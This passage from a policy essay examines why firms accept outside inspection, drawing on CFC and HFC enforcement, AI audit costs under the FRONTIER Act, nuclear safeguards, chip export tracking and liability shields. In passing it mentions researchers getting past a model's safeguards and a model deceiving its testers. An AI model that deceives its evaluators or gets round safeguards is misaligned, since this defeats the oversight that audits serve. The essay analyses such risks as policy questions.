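None of this shows that DuPont wanted its factories inspected, and the treaty it supported did not provide for inspections. Chemical companies had reported their CFC production through their trade association since the 1970s, though no law required them to. The figures were good enough for DuPont's scientists to see that demand was growing again.

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments tell the treaty's secretariat every year how much of each controlled chemical their countries produced, imported and exported, and a committee of members looks into cases of non-compliance. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Protocol has no inspectors who can enter a chemical plant. It did restrict trade from the start. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and they later had to stop exporting to them as well.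 These restrictions gave countries a strong reason to join and kept producers from escaping the limits by moving to a non-member country, but they did not provide a way to check whether a member's figures were true.

Governments' production reports were not always true. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China.

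Manufacturers became keener on enforcement when illegal products started to undercut them. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in most refrigeration, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the European Union began to limit their supply in 2015. Prices rose steeply, and smugglers brought in HFCs outside the quota system. By then companies such as Honeywell and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerants business, were selling patented replacements with much less effect on the climate. Smuggled HFCs reduced demand for both these replacements and the companies' legal HFCs. The manufacturers' European trade group hired private investigators, set up a confidential tip line and pressed governments for stricter customs checks and heavier penalties.

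They did seek enforcement, but mainly at ports and against other people's shipments. The American record is similar. Chemours and Honeywell supported the 2020 law that is phasing down HFCs, and American producers had earlier won import duties on Chinese HFC blends. The EPA's rules under the 2020 law required companies to have outside auditors check their HFC reports and to put a code on every cylinder so that inspectors could trace it. Distributors and contractors sued, and a court struck down the cylinder tracking in 2023. The audits are closer to binding verification, but the EPA added them after the law passed, so the companies' support for the law is weak evidence of whether they wanted to be audited themselves.

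A firm that gains by burdening or excluding competitors has reason to want checks on them, but no similar reason to want thorough checks on itself unless the law can't impose one without the other.

### What an audit costs an AI developer

An AI audit is mostly a fixed cost, since examining a model takes about as much work whether a thousand or a billion people use it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at the lowest of their four levels costs $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the second level $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

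Suppose the full cost, including the staff who answer the auditor's questions, is $10 million a year. One firm is a leader with annual revenue of $50 billion, and the other is just above the upper threshold of the FRONTIER Act, which works out to about $1.67 billion a year.

| Yearly cost of verification | Share of the leader's revenue | Share of revenue just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.002% | 0.06% |
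| $10 million | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| $100 million | 0.2% | 6% |

The smaller firm always pays a share 30 times as large. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 produced a smaller gap by requiring auditors to check companies' financial controls. After it passed, the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*.

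But 0.6 percent of revenue will not drive a frontier developer out of business. To reach the upper tier, a firm must also have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A $10 million bill is 0.3 percent of the average annual spending that implies, and less than such a firm might lose on one failed training run. As in the two-firm example, a fixed cost that drives no competitor out makes the leader slightly poorer. On these estimates, audit fees give a leading developer no reason to support the FRONTIER Act.

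Changes that an auditor demands could cost far more than the audit. If a developer has to hold back a model for two months while it rebuilds its safeguards, it loses sales and may fall behind. A leader that already has good safeguards would suffer less, much as unionised factories did under OSHA. But the bill as introduced doesn't make developers wait for an auditor's approval before they release a model, so the size of this advantage depends on what the government's regulations require for corrective action.

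### Exempt, open and foreign rivals

Lawmakers usually respond to complaints that rules hurt small firms by exempting them, which moves the burden to mid-sized firms. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined a small sample of companies that had outgrown their exemption from having auditors check their financial controls. In the year they lost it, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent. Exemption also had a drawback, since among 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts, 73 percent of the exempt ones reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 percent of the others.

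The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the leading companies. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that companies without a frontier model, the great majority of the industry, would have no duties under the bill. The firms most likely to be squeezed are those that have just crossed a threshold and must compete with leaders many times their size.

An exemption also gives exempt firms an advantage over the leader. In the two-firm example, the leader loses 52 and the exempt rival gains 27. A leading developer should perhaps most fear a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales. The bill's revenue test would exempt such a laboratory from audits. King calls this a loophole and, like Anthropic, would let either revenue or spending trigger the heaviest duties. That change would make the public safer, since a model's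 danger doesn't depend on its maker's income, but it would also benefit Anthropic.

**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no exemption for these models, and the House bill lists the release of weights among changes that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An audit before release would cost open and closed developers about the same, but problems found after release are harder for an open developer to fix. It cannot retrieve the published weights or add a filter overnight, as a company running a model on its own servers can, and users can train the safeguards out of their own copies.

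A rule that requires lasting control over safeguards could therefore cost closed developers little and be impossible for open developers to meet, like the product standard in Salop and Scheffman's example. It could also be the right rule. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer's inability to recall it is a reason for more caution, even if a closed competitor profits from the rule.

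Foreign developers pose the opposite problem for a leader, because they may escape the rule. The bill covers any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to include a Chinese laboratory that offers its model to Americans. But an American regulator would struggle to audit or fine a laboratory that has no staff or property in the United States and posts its model's weights online. American companies could then download the model and sell access to it.

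Cheap models of this kind limit what any leader can gain by burdening its American competitors. If customers can switch to an uninspected foreign model that is almost as good, the leader can't raise its price. Like the refrigerant manufacturers, it then has an interest in keeping uninspected imports out. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House proposed a partial restriction of this kind, a ban by the United States and its closest partners on Chinese models that endanger users' privacy or security. At the time the company was not asking for mandatory audits of its own models.

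### Safeguards as the substitute

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to DuPont's new refrigerants would be better safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, systems that monitor AI agents, and security against model theft. Customers won't pay much for protection against harm to strangers, just as they wouldn't pay more for a refrigerant that spared the ozone layer. A law that required strong safeguards would create demand for them. A developer that already had them could keep selling its models while competitors caught up, or license its safeguards to them.

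The comparison with DuPont fails on price. DuPont could charge several times as much for its substitute as for CFCs because the substitute replaced them and few companies could make it. A safeguard adds cost to a product that stays the same, and much of the knowledge behind it is easy to copy once researchers publish it. CFCs were also a mature business with poor margins, which made them easier to give up, whereas frontier developers are still competing fiercely to sell the models that the rules would restrict.

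Once industry conceded that it could develop CFC substitutes within about five years, regulators had a much stronger case for ending CFC production, and they later restricted some of the substitutes too. An AI developer that proves a safeguard is practical may likewise find that the next law requires it and a later one requires something stricter. DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded. Developers that invest in safeguards partly because they expect a law might also stop if Congress loses interest.

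A safeguards business would depend on verification much more than DuPont's did. A chemist can easily test whether a refrigerant contains chlorine, so a ban on CFCs protected the market for substitutes without anyone inspecting how DuPont made them. Safeguards are more like Akerlof's used cars, whose quality buyers cannot easily judge, so a law that accepted written promises would let a careless developer make the same promise as a careful one without spending the money to keep it. A developer with better safeguards should therefore want inspectors who can tell the difference, and be willing to let them into its own systems.

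That gives a safety-minded leader a commercial reason to support thorough audits, if its lead in safeguards is large and likely to last. Neither condition is obviously met at present. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards within days of its release. A developer that doubts its safeguards would rather not have an outsider compare them with a competitor's.

### The charge of entrenchment

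Critics from across American politics say the leading developers want regulation to protect themselves from competition. The Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) compares them to the airlines that captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years. Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warned in September that rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His warning is more credible because he would presumably profit if Anthropic became entrenched, although he also backs younger technology companies that might have to comply with the rules.

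Others accept the need for regulation but distrust the companies' part in it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse".

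The airline comparison fits what developers requested in 2023 better than what Congress is considering now. The Civil Aeronautics Board could keep a new airline out by refusing it a certificate, and existing airlines could argue against the application. The licensing of frontier models that Sam Altman and Microsoft proposed would have given an AI agency a similar power. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers register and pay a fee, and those that didn't would be fined $10,000 a day. But registering means filing a statement about ownership and contacts, and the government would not decide whether the market needs another developer.

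The behaviour of the other leading firms also counts against the idea that support for the bill is simply an attempt to keep competitors out. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could all pay for audits more easily than any start-up. If the bill were an effective way to exclude competitors, they should be supporting it too, yet none of them seems to have endorsed it. Meta may fear the bill's effect on open-weight models, but that doesn't explain the others' silence.

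The critics have a stronger case when they turn to the bill's details. A large developer's safety framework must consider "widely-accepted" industry practices, and the leading companies will have written many of those. If their way of testing a model becomes the standard, they comply by doing what they already do, while a newcomer with a different and possibly better method has to explain its choice. This can happen without bad faith, because regulators naturally turn to the companies with the most experience.

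The timetable for hiring verifiers also favours established firms. Developers already in the top tier would have a year to hire an independent verification organization, but a company that enters the tier later would have only 90 days. Few organisations will have both the expertise and the required independence from the AI industry, and the leaders may already have hired most of them. A newcomer that could not find one in time would face fines of up to $1 million a day. Under the bill, Congress's audit office would report each year on the market for verifiers, which would expose a shortage but not relieve it. Giving newcomers a year as well, and suspending the fines when no licensed verifier is available, would remove most of this advantage without weakening the inspection.

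## Inspection in exchange for permission to export

A government can also link inspection to foreign sales alone. It forbids unlicensed exports of a sensitive product and grants a licence, or grants one faster, if the exporter or its customer accepts inspection.

This is close to market access, because in both cases a firm accepts inspection to save a sale, but a different government sets the terms. Germany's own government kept American pork out of Germany. An export ban comes from the seller's government, which worries about what foreign buyers will do with the product. (The chemical treaty's trade limits worked in both directions.)

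Inspectors usually visit the customer, so the exporter can make the sale without having its own factories inspected. Exporters should find that attractive, but a good inspection will sometimes show that the customer should not have the product, and the exporter then loses the business.

### Nuclear fuel and West German industry

In the 1960s most utilities that wanted nuclear power ordered reactors that ran on enriched uranium, and the US government was almost the only seller of that fuel in the West. It sold the fuel only under safeguards, meaning accounts and inspections to check that nobody had moved nuclear material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, made this a general rule. It required members without nuclear weapons to put all their civil nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also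 barred all members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the agency's safeguards applied to it.

West German companies disliked the bargain. They were developing reactors, fuel plants and gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, and they hoped to sell them abroad. Siemens won an order for a power reactor in Argentina in 1968. An inspector might carry design details home to a competitor, and some inspectors would come from the Soviet bloc. Inspections could also interrupt production. American and British suppliers would have neither problem, because the treaty did not require countries with nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. Japanese and Italian industry had similar complaints.

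On 2 December 1967, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear plants as well, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

The offers removed the formal inequality but left much of the practical inequality. The IAEA could choose which American plants to visit, and it had little reason to spend money looking for secret weapons production in a country that already had thousands of nuclear weapons. If inspectors choose five of 200 eligible plants, an American plant has a one in 40 chance of inspection, while a comparable German plant is certain to be inspected. The offers were also slow to take effect. Britain's agreement with the agency came into force in 1978 and the American one in 1980.

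The offers also could not keep a German centrifuge design secret. West Germany took up that problem in the negotiations over how inspection would work. Researchers at Karlsruhe, led by the physicist Wolf Häfele, argued that inspectors could measure the flow of nuclear material at a few strategic points and leave the rest of the plant alone. The treaty's preamble endorses this idea, and the IAEA's model agreement of 1971 confines most routine inspections to such points. The agreement also lets a country object to individual inspectors and keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises.

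These limits probably helped the companies more than the American and British offers did, because they protected every German plant, starting with the first inspection. The offers were more useful to the West German government, which had to answer the charge that the treaty discriminated against Germans. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. Its companies had never asked for inspection, but they needed fuel and export orders, and by then the inspections were tolerable.

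India held out for much longer. It refused to join the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 and lost most of its nuclear imports. By 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity, largely for lack of uranium. The supplier countries lifted their ban that year, and India agreed to put 14 of its 22 existing and planned power reactors under safeguards. Three decades of exclusion had led to only partial inspection of a country that could run a nuclear industry, though badly, without imports.

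### Validated end-users in China

The United States offered individual factories a similar exchange in 2007. Its validated end-user programme covered companies in China and later India that bought American technology for civilian use. According to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a company that passed a review by several government agencies and accepted continuing duties could receive listed items without a licence for each.

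An applicant had to disclose its ownership, its customers and what it would make with the technology. It also had to keep records, agree to visits by American officials and show that it could keep the technology from military users. In return it could plan ahead, which matters because a chip factory needs a steady supply of tools and spare parts, and an individual licence can take months.

The status became much more valuable in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix made a large share of their memory chips there. A year later the Commerce Department gave their Chinese plants open-ended permission, as validated end-users, to import American tools.

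Less than two years later, on 29 August 2025, the department announced that it would withdraw the status from both companies' plants, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC then disclosed that its plant in Nanjing would lose it too. All three companies would need licences from 31 December. The department called the arrangement a loophole that gave foreign companies a privilege no American-owned plant had. It did not accuse the companies of diverting technology or refusing a visit. It planned to grant licences to keep the plants running but not to expand or upgrade them, and it expected about 1,000 extra applications a year. Around the new year it gave the companies licences for 2026.

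Suppose validated status saves a plant $10 million a year, after the running cost of inspection, and qualifying costs $60 million in new record systems and separate production lines. If there is a 10 percent chance that the government withdraws the status at the end of each year, it lasts ten years on average and is worth $100 million. At 20 percent, it lasts five years on average and is worth $50 million, which is less than the cost of qualifying, so the plant should not apply. An honest company can limit its risk of losing the status for cheating, but it cannot control whether the policy changes.

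The withdrawal did less damage than it might have because the plants kept operating. But the next company offered such status may reasonably doubt that a clean record will protect it. A fixed term, with early withdrawal only for a proven violation, would restore some of that protection. It would also prevent the government from withdrawing the status early if its view of China changed, which is presumably why the original status had no such guarantee.

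### Checking where AI chips are

The United States also bars exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have been evading the ban. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, has mostly resisted a legal requirement to track them.

The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes three ways to establish a chip's location under the bill: inspecting the facility, relying on a company's attestation, or having the chip respond to a signal. An attestation is only a promise, so whether the bill produced real verification or just paperwork would depend on which method the government chose.

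The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the time t between sending the message and receiving the reply. The chip can be at most ct/2 away, where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can slow the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the key and use it on a machine near the server.

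A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. It also doesn't require a way to turn the chip off, the feature Nvidia attacked most forcefully. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them. This argument is sound against a remote off switch but much weaker against a location check, though any added function creates some opportunity for attackers.

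Nvidia also had a commercial reason to state its position in absolute terms. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned it to explain alleged backdoors in a chip it was selling there. A customer who suspects that a chip sends information to the US government may buy from another company, so an American tracking rule could cost Nvidia sales that American law allows.

Another objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. But what Nvidia did next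 supports his account.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that the tool can confirm the identity and location of equipment for government audits and already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

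So Nvidia can track at least some chips and is willing to make customers accept tracking. But this is a private rule, so Nvidia decides which customers it covers and what happens to those who refuse, and could drop it next year. Nvidia announced the requirement one day before House members questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors, so the announcement looks more like an attempt to prevent a stricter rule than a sign that Nvidia wanted one.

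### Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied this. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law and had never knowingly diverted chips.

Huang's account of one customer is the best available evidence on what a seller's own inspections can achieve. He said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia checked its shipments to Megaspeed, but Megaspeed blocked some inspections. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said Nvidia got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the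 boxes". Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Nvidia could refuse to sell more to Megaspeed, but it could not force the company to open boxes already delivered. Under binding verification, refusing an inspector would be an offence, so the government could act without first proving smuggling.

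Huang blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow, in which chips reach China through "our customers' customers' customer". That is a reason to check the chip itself, because a location signal still works after the chip has been resold three times. But the signal doesn't work without power, and Huang said that equipment often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before anyone set it up. A tracking law would therefore need a deadline for each chip to report its location, and inspectors to look for the chips that don't.

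The hearing improved the prospects for legislation. The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, another bill to tighten controls on chip exports, both have bipartisan support, but neither is law. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In the inequality, q has risen for Nvidia, and opposing a moderate tracking rule now carries a greater risk of something worse. Nvidia says it supports government limits on the types and quantities of chips that can go to sensitive countries. That is a concession, but a limit on quantity doesn't show where the chips end up.

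### Whether inspected buyers get more chips

Nvidia would have a better reason to support tracking if it could export tracked chips to more places. The US government has come close to offering this several times.

In October 2024 it extended validated status to data centres. An approved centre could receive advanced chips under a general authorisation, but its host country also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to give buyers and countries access to large clusters of chips if they accepted safety and security measures.

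Nvidia attacked the rule as a "regulatory morass", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. Its reaction makes sense, because the rule restricted sales to many countries that Nvidia had been supplying freely, then offered to restore those sales under conditions. Nvidia did better by fighting the restriction than it would have by accepting the inspection, because in May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

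The most valuable permission, to sell to China, came with little inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from January 2026, ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences to sell China the H200, a powerful but no longer leading Nvidia chip. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test each product's performance, and buyers needed procedures for screening their own customers. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but not who will be using the chip a year later. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reported that President Trump had announced the sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee. Nvidia gained access mainly by paying for it, and because US–China talks could widen or cancel such a deal,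 the company had little reason to expect that better tracking would secure the next one.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives the government more export permissions to offer in exchange for inspection. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian data centre company cannot get this exemption by accepting more inspection than its American competitor.

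Congress or the Commerce Department could change that by exempting sales to any data centre in those countries from licensing if the data centre admits inspectors and its chips respond to location checks. Nvidia now has to apply for these sales one by one, so the exemption would speed them up. Its customers would bear most of the burden. But the exemption would have to last longer than Samsung's did, and senators would have to accept more exports. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China locked and the key thrown away, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). If Congress passes a tracking law in this mood, it may require inspection without allowing more exports in return.

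Inspectors would need to know who is using the chips as well as where they are, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without moving them. The November rule therefore requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the exporter knows it will provide companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. To check compliance, inspectors would have to see the data centre's customer records as well as its chips.

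### Models sold as a remote service

A frontier developer has even less to ship, because its foreign customers send requests to servers that may be in Virginia and the model's weights never leave the country. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced weights, but the November rule removed that control too. Without a standing ban on exports, the government can't offer permission to export in exchange for an audit.

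The order against Fable in June showed that Washington can cut off a model's foreign users, and Anthropic regained them partly by promising to let officials test future models. Suppose foreign customers supply half of a developer's profit of 100, and inspection costs 5. If passing inspection guarantees an export licence, the developer should accept inspection once the chance of a ban exceeds 10 percent. If passing gives only a 50 percent chance of a licence, the threshold is 20 percent. A lasting ban on that scale seems unlikely, because it would damage America's own leading companies and send their customers to Chinese models.

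Permission to serve foreigners would in some ways be easier to police than permission to export chips. The developer runs the model, keeps logs and can cut off a customer in seconds, whereas Nvidia cannot retrieve a smuggled chip. But in June Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and a company can rent access through an intermediary just as it can rent chips.

Export inspection would also cover only part of what needs to be verified. Nuclear safeguards inspectors check whether anyone has diverted material to weapons, and leave reactor safety to national regulators and a body that American operators set up. AI export inspectors would similarly check who can use a model and whether anyone could steal it. They could approve a developer on both counts even if its model was deceiving the people testing it.

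The two kinds of inspection overlap most on security against theft. A developer that wants faster service or cheaper power may put its weights in a data centre abroad. The government could require an independent security audit first, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake in the site would probably accept. However, the Diffusion Rule's weight control covered only closed models. A new rule with the same gap would let a developer avoid the audit by publishing its weights, which would make them available to anyone.

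The nuclear bargain fits foreign developers better than American ones. A company in Singapore or Brazil that needs thousands of Nvidia chips to train a model is in roughly the position West Germany was in when it needed American uranium, and the United States could make inspection of the training a condition of the export licence. American developers buy their chips at home and would escape inspection, so foreign developers would complain of unequal burdens, as German industry did. The United States could respond as Johnson did, by opening its own developers to the same inspectors. The foreign complaints would give the government a diplomatic reason to do so, but they would not give American developers a commercial reason to ask for inspection.

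## Protection from liability

American developers do face one risk at home that a legislature could reduce, lawsuits from people their models harm. A law can offer to limit those lawsuits for firms that accept inspection. Liability cover is any legal limit on the damages a firm must pay, granted in return for compliance. It raises V, the firm's profit under the rule, in the inequality for a firm's choice.

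### Six forms of cover

Suppose an accident leads to claims of $100 million and the victims have an even chance of winning. The table uses invented figures to show how each form of cover might change the result.

| Form of cover | How it works | Firm expects to pay | Victims expect to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Victims must prove their case in the usual way | $50 million | $50 million |
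| Compliance as evidence of care | A jury may count compliance in the firm's favour | $45 million | $45 million |
| Presumption against fault | The court assumes the firm was careful unless victims prove otherwise | $30 million | $30 million |
| Damages cap of $20 million | The firm pays no more than the cap, even if it was careless | $10 million | $10 million |
| Safe harbour | A firm that complied pays only if it was reckless or intended the harm | $5 million | $5 million |
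| Preemption of injury suits | Federal law bars the claims | Nothing | Nothing |
| Government compensation | A public fund pays without proof of fault, in place of lawsuits | Its share of any tax | Perhaps $60 million |

American courts already generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care, so a law that promises only that treatment adds little. Preemption is worth more than the table suggests because it lets a judge dismiss a case before the victims' lawyers see any company documents.

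The cap becomes more valuable to a firm than the safe harbour when the harm is very large. If the claims were $10 billion, the firm would pay, on average, $500 million under a safe harbour that failed 5 percent of the time and $10 million under the $20 million cap. A company that fears one enormous accident should therefore prefer a cap.

Government compensation is the only form of liability protection that can leave victims better off, because a fund can pay people who would have lost in court. Someone else then pays, usually taxpayers or the product's buyers.

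### A firm cannot pay more than it owns

The economist Steven Shavell described a limit on the value of liability protection in a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem". If a firm can cause more harm than it can pay for, bankruptcy already protects it from the excess. It will spend too little on safety, and it has little reason to buy insurance for losses it would never have to pay.

Let H be the harm from a disaster, A the firm's assets and p the yearly probability of the disaster. The expected harm each year is pH, but the firm's expected payment is at most p times the smaller of H and A. If a disaster would cost $500 billion, the firm owns $50 billion and the probability is 1 percent a year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the firm's expected payment is at most $500 million.

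Expected harm = 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion a year

Expected payment = 0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion a year, at most

So complete immunity from liability for this disaster is worth at most $0.5 billion a year to the firm. It is worth less if victims might fail to prove their case, or if the disaster would drive away enough customers to ruin the firm anyway.

With the same numbers, liability alone produces too little care. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the probability would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, but a firm that counted only its own money would not buy it, because it would save the firm only $0.25 billion in damages.

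Half a billion dollars is still 50 times the $10 million annual cost of verification assumed in the earlier example. But the firm acts on its own estimate of p. If its managers put p at 1 in 5,000, immunity is worth only $10 million a year to them, and at any lower estimate it is worth less than the audit costs. Offers of immunity should therefore be least persuasive to the managers who are most confident in their safeguards.

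### Nuclear operators and the Price-Anderson Act

In 1954 Congress first allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors, subject to licensing and inspection by the Atomic Energy Commission. The companies accepted these conditions because the alternative was to stay out of the business. They were much less willing to accept liability for accidents. Private insurers were offering about $60 million of cover for each reactor, while a government study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Westinghouse and General Electric told Congress that they could not risk their whole companies on reactors.

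The Price-Anderson Act passed that September. It made operators of large reactors buy the private insurance available and promised another $500 million from the government. It also capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, which was 8 percent of the study's worst case.

The same law gave a committee of reactor safety experts a permanent legal role, and required it to publish its report on each application to build a power reactor. It also required a public hearing. Senator Clinton Anderson wanted these changes because the commission had approved a reactor near Detroit despite the committee's doubts. The industry got its liability cap and Anderson got more open reviews, which makes this the closest historical example of trading liability protection for verification. But the companies had already accepted licensing and inspection three years earlier, so the cap's main effect was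 to get them to invest.

Congress later improved the terms for victims and taxpayers. In 1966 it arranged for operators to give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims would not have to prove negligence. In 1975 it began to replace the government's money with a pool funded by the operators. If an accident at one plant exhausts its insurance, which is now $500 million, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes up to about $160 million. The total available is roughly $16 billion.

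### Vaccines

Vaccine makers had been federally licensed and inspected since 1902, and for most of that time they had no special protection from lawsuits. In the early 1980s parents began to sue in large numbers over the whooping cough vaccine, which they blamed for brain damage. The Supreme Court later recounted that nine such suits were filed from 1978 to 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

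The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a fund that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. The fund is financed by a tax on each dose, now 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue. They may then reject its award and sue the manufacturer, but they cannot recover damages for unavoidable side effects of a properly made and labelled vaccine. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act bars any claim that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

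The fund has paid more than $5 billion, partly to people who could not have proved negligence. But the law limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000, a figure Congress has never raised for inflation.

The law added duties to keep records and report injuries, but the protection came 84 years after inspection began. The government granted it to keep manufacturers in a business that it needed and they could easily leave. AI developers have much less of this leverage, since they are competing fiercely to stay in their market.

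### Medical devices and drugs

American courts have treated medical devices and drugs in opposite ways, although the FDA reviews both. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery during heart surgery. The FDA had approved the device through its most thorough process, premarket approval, and federal device law bars states from adding different "requirements". The Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict can be such a requirement, so the patient could not sue over the approved design or label.

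In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug the wrong way. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, but the Court still upheld damages of nearly $7 million because the law on drugs had no similar clause and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning itself.

Immunity does not seem to be a condition for companies to support oversight. If it were, drug makers should have been more hostile to the FDA than device makers were, but brand-name drug companies agreed in 1992 to pay fees for faster FDA reviews, with no immunity in return. The device makers' protection cannot explain their attitude to the original law either. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented in *Riegel*, found no sign that Congress meant to bar injury suits when it wrote the clause in 1976, and companies did not start using it as a defence until years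 later.

Device makers also passed up the protection when they had an easier way to reach the market. A device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale can go through a shorter review. The Court held in 1996 that this review does not block lawsuits. It took the FDA about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full approval. In 2005 the agency cleared 3,148 devices through the shorter review and gave full approval to 32. This is weak evidence, because many of the 3,148 were low-risk products whose makers needed little protection, but it suggests few firms will ask for a much deeper inspection just to avoid lawsuits.

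A better example of liability protection attracting firms to inspection is the SAFETY Act of 2002, which Congress passed after insurers cut back their terrorism coverage. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review an anti-terrorism product. If the department approves it, the company's liability after an attack is capped at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. Hundreds of products and services have qualified, including the National Football League's stadium security standards. The firms volunteered for these reviews, so liability protection can be enough to attract them, but a voluntary programme leaves out any firm that would rather risk full liability.

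### OpenAI and the Illinois shield

The most generous offer of liability protection in AI required no outside inspection. Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in February 2026. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or $100 million of computing to train, and would have shielded their developers from liability for "critical harms". These were harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage, and that involved either weapons of mass destruction or a model doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

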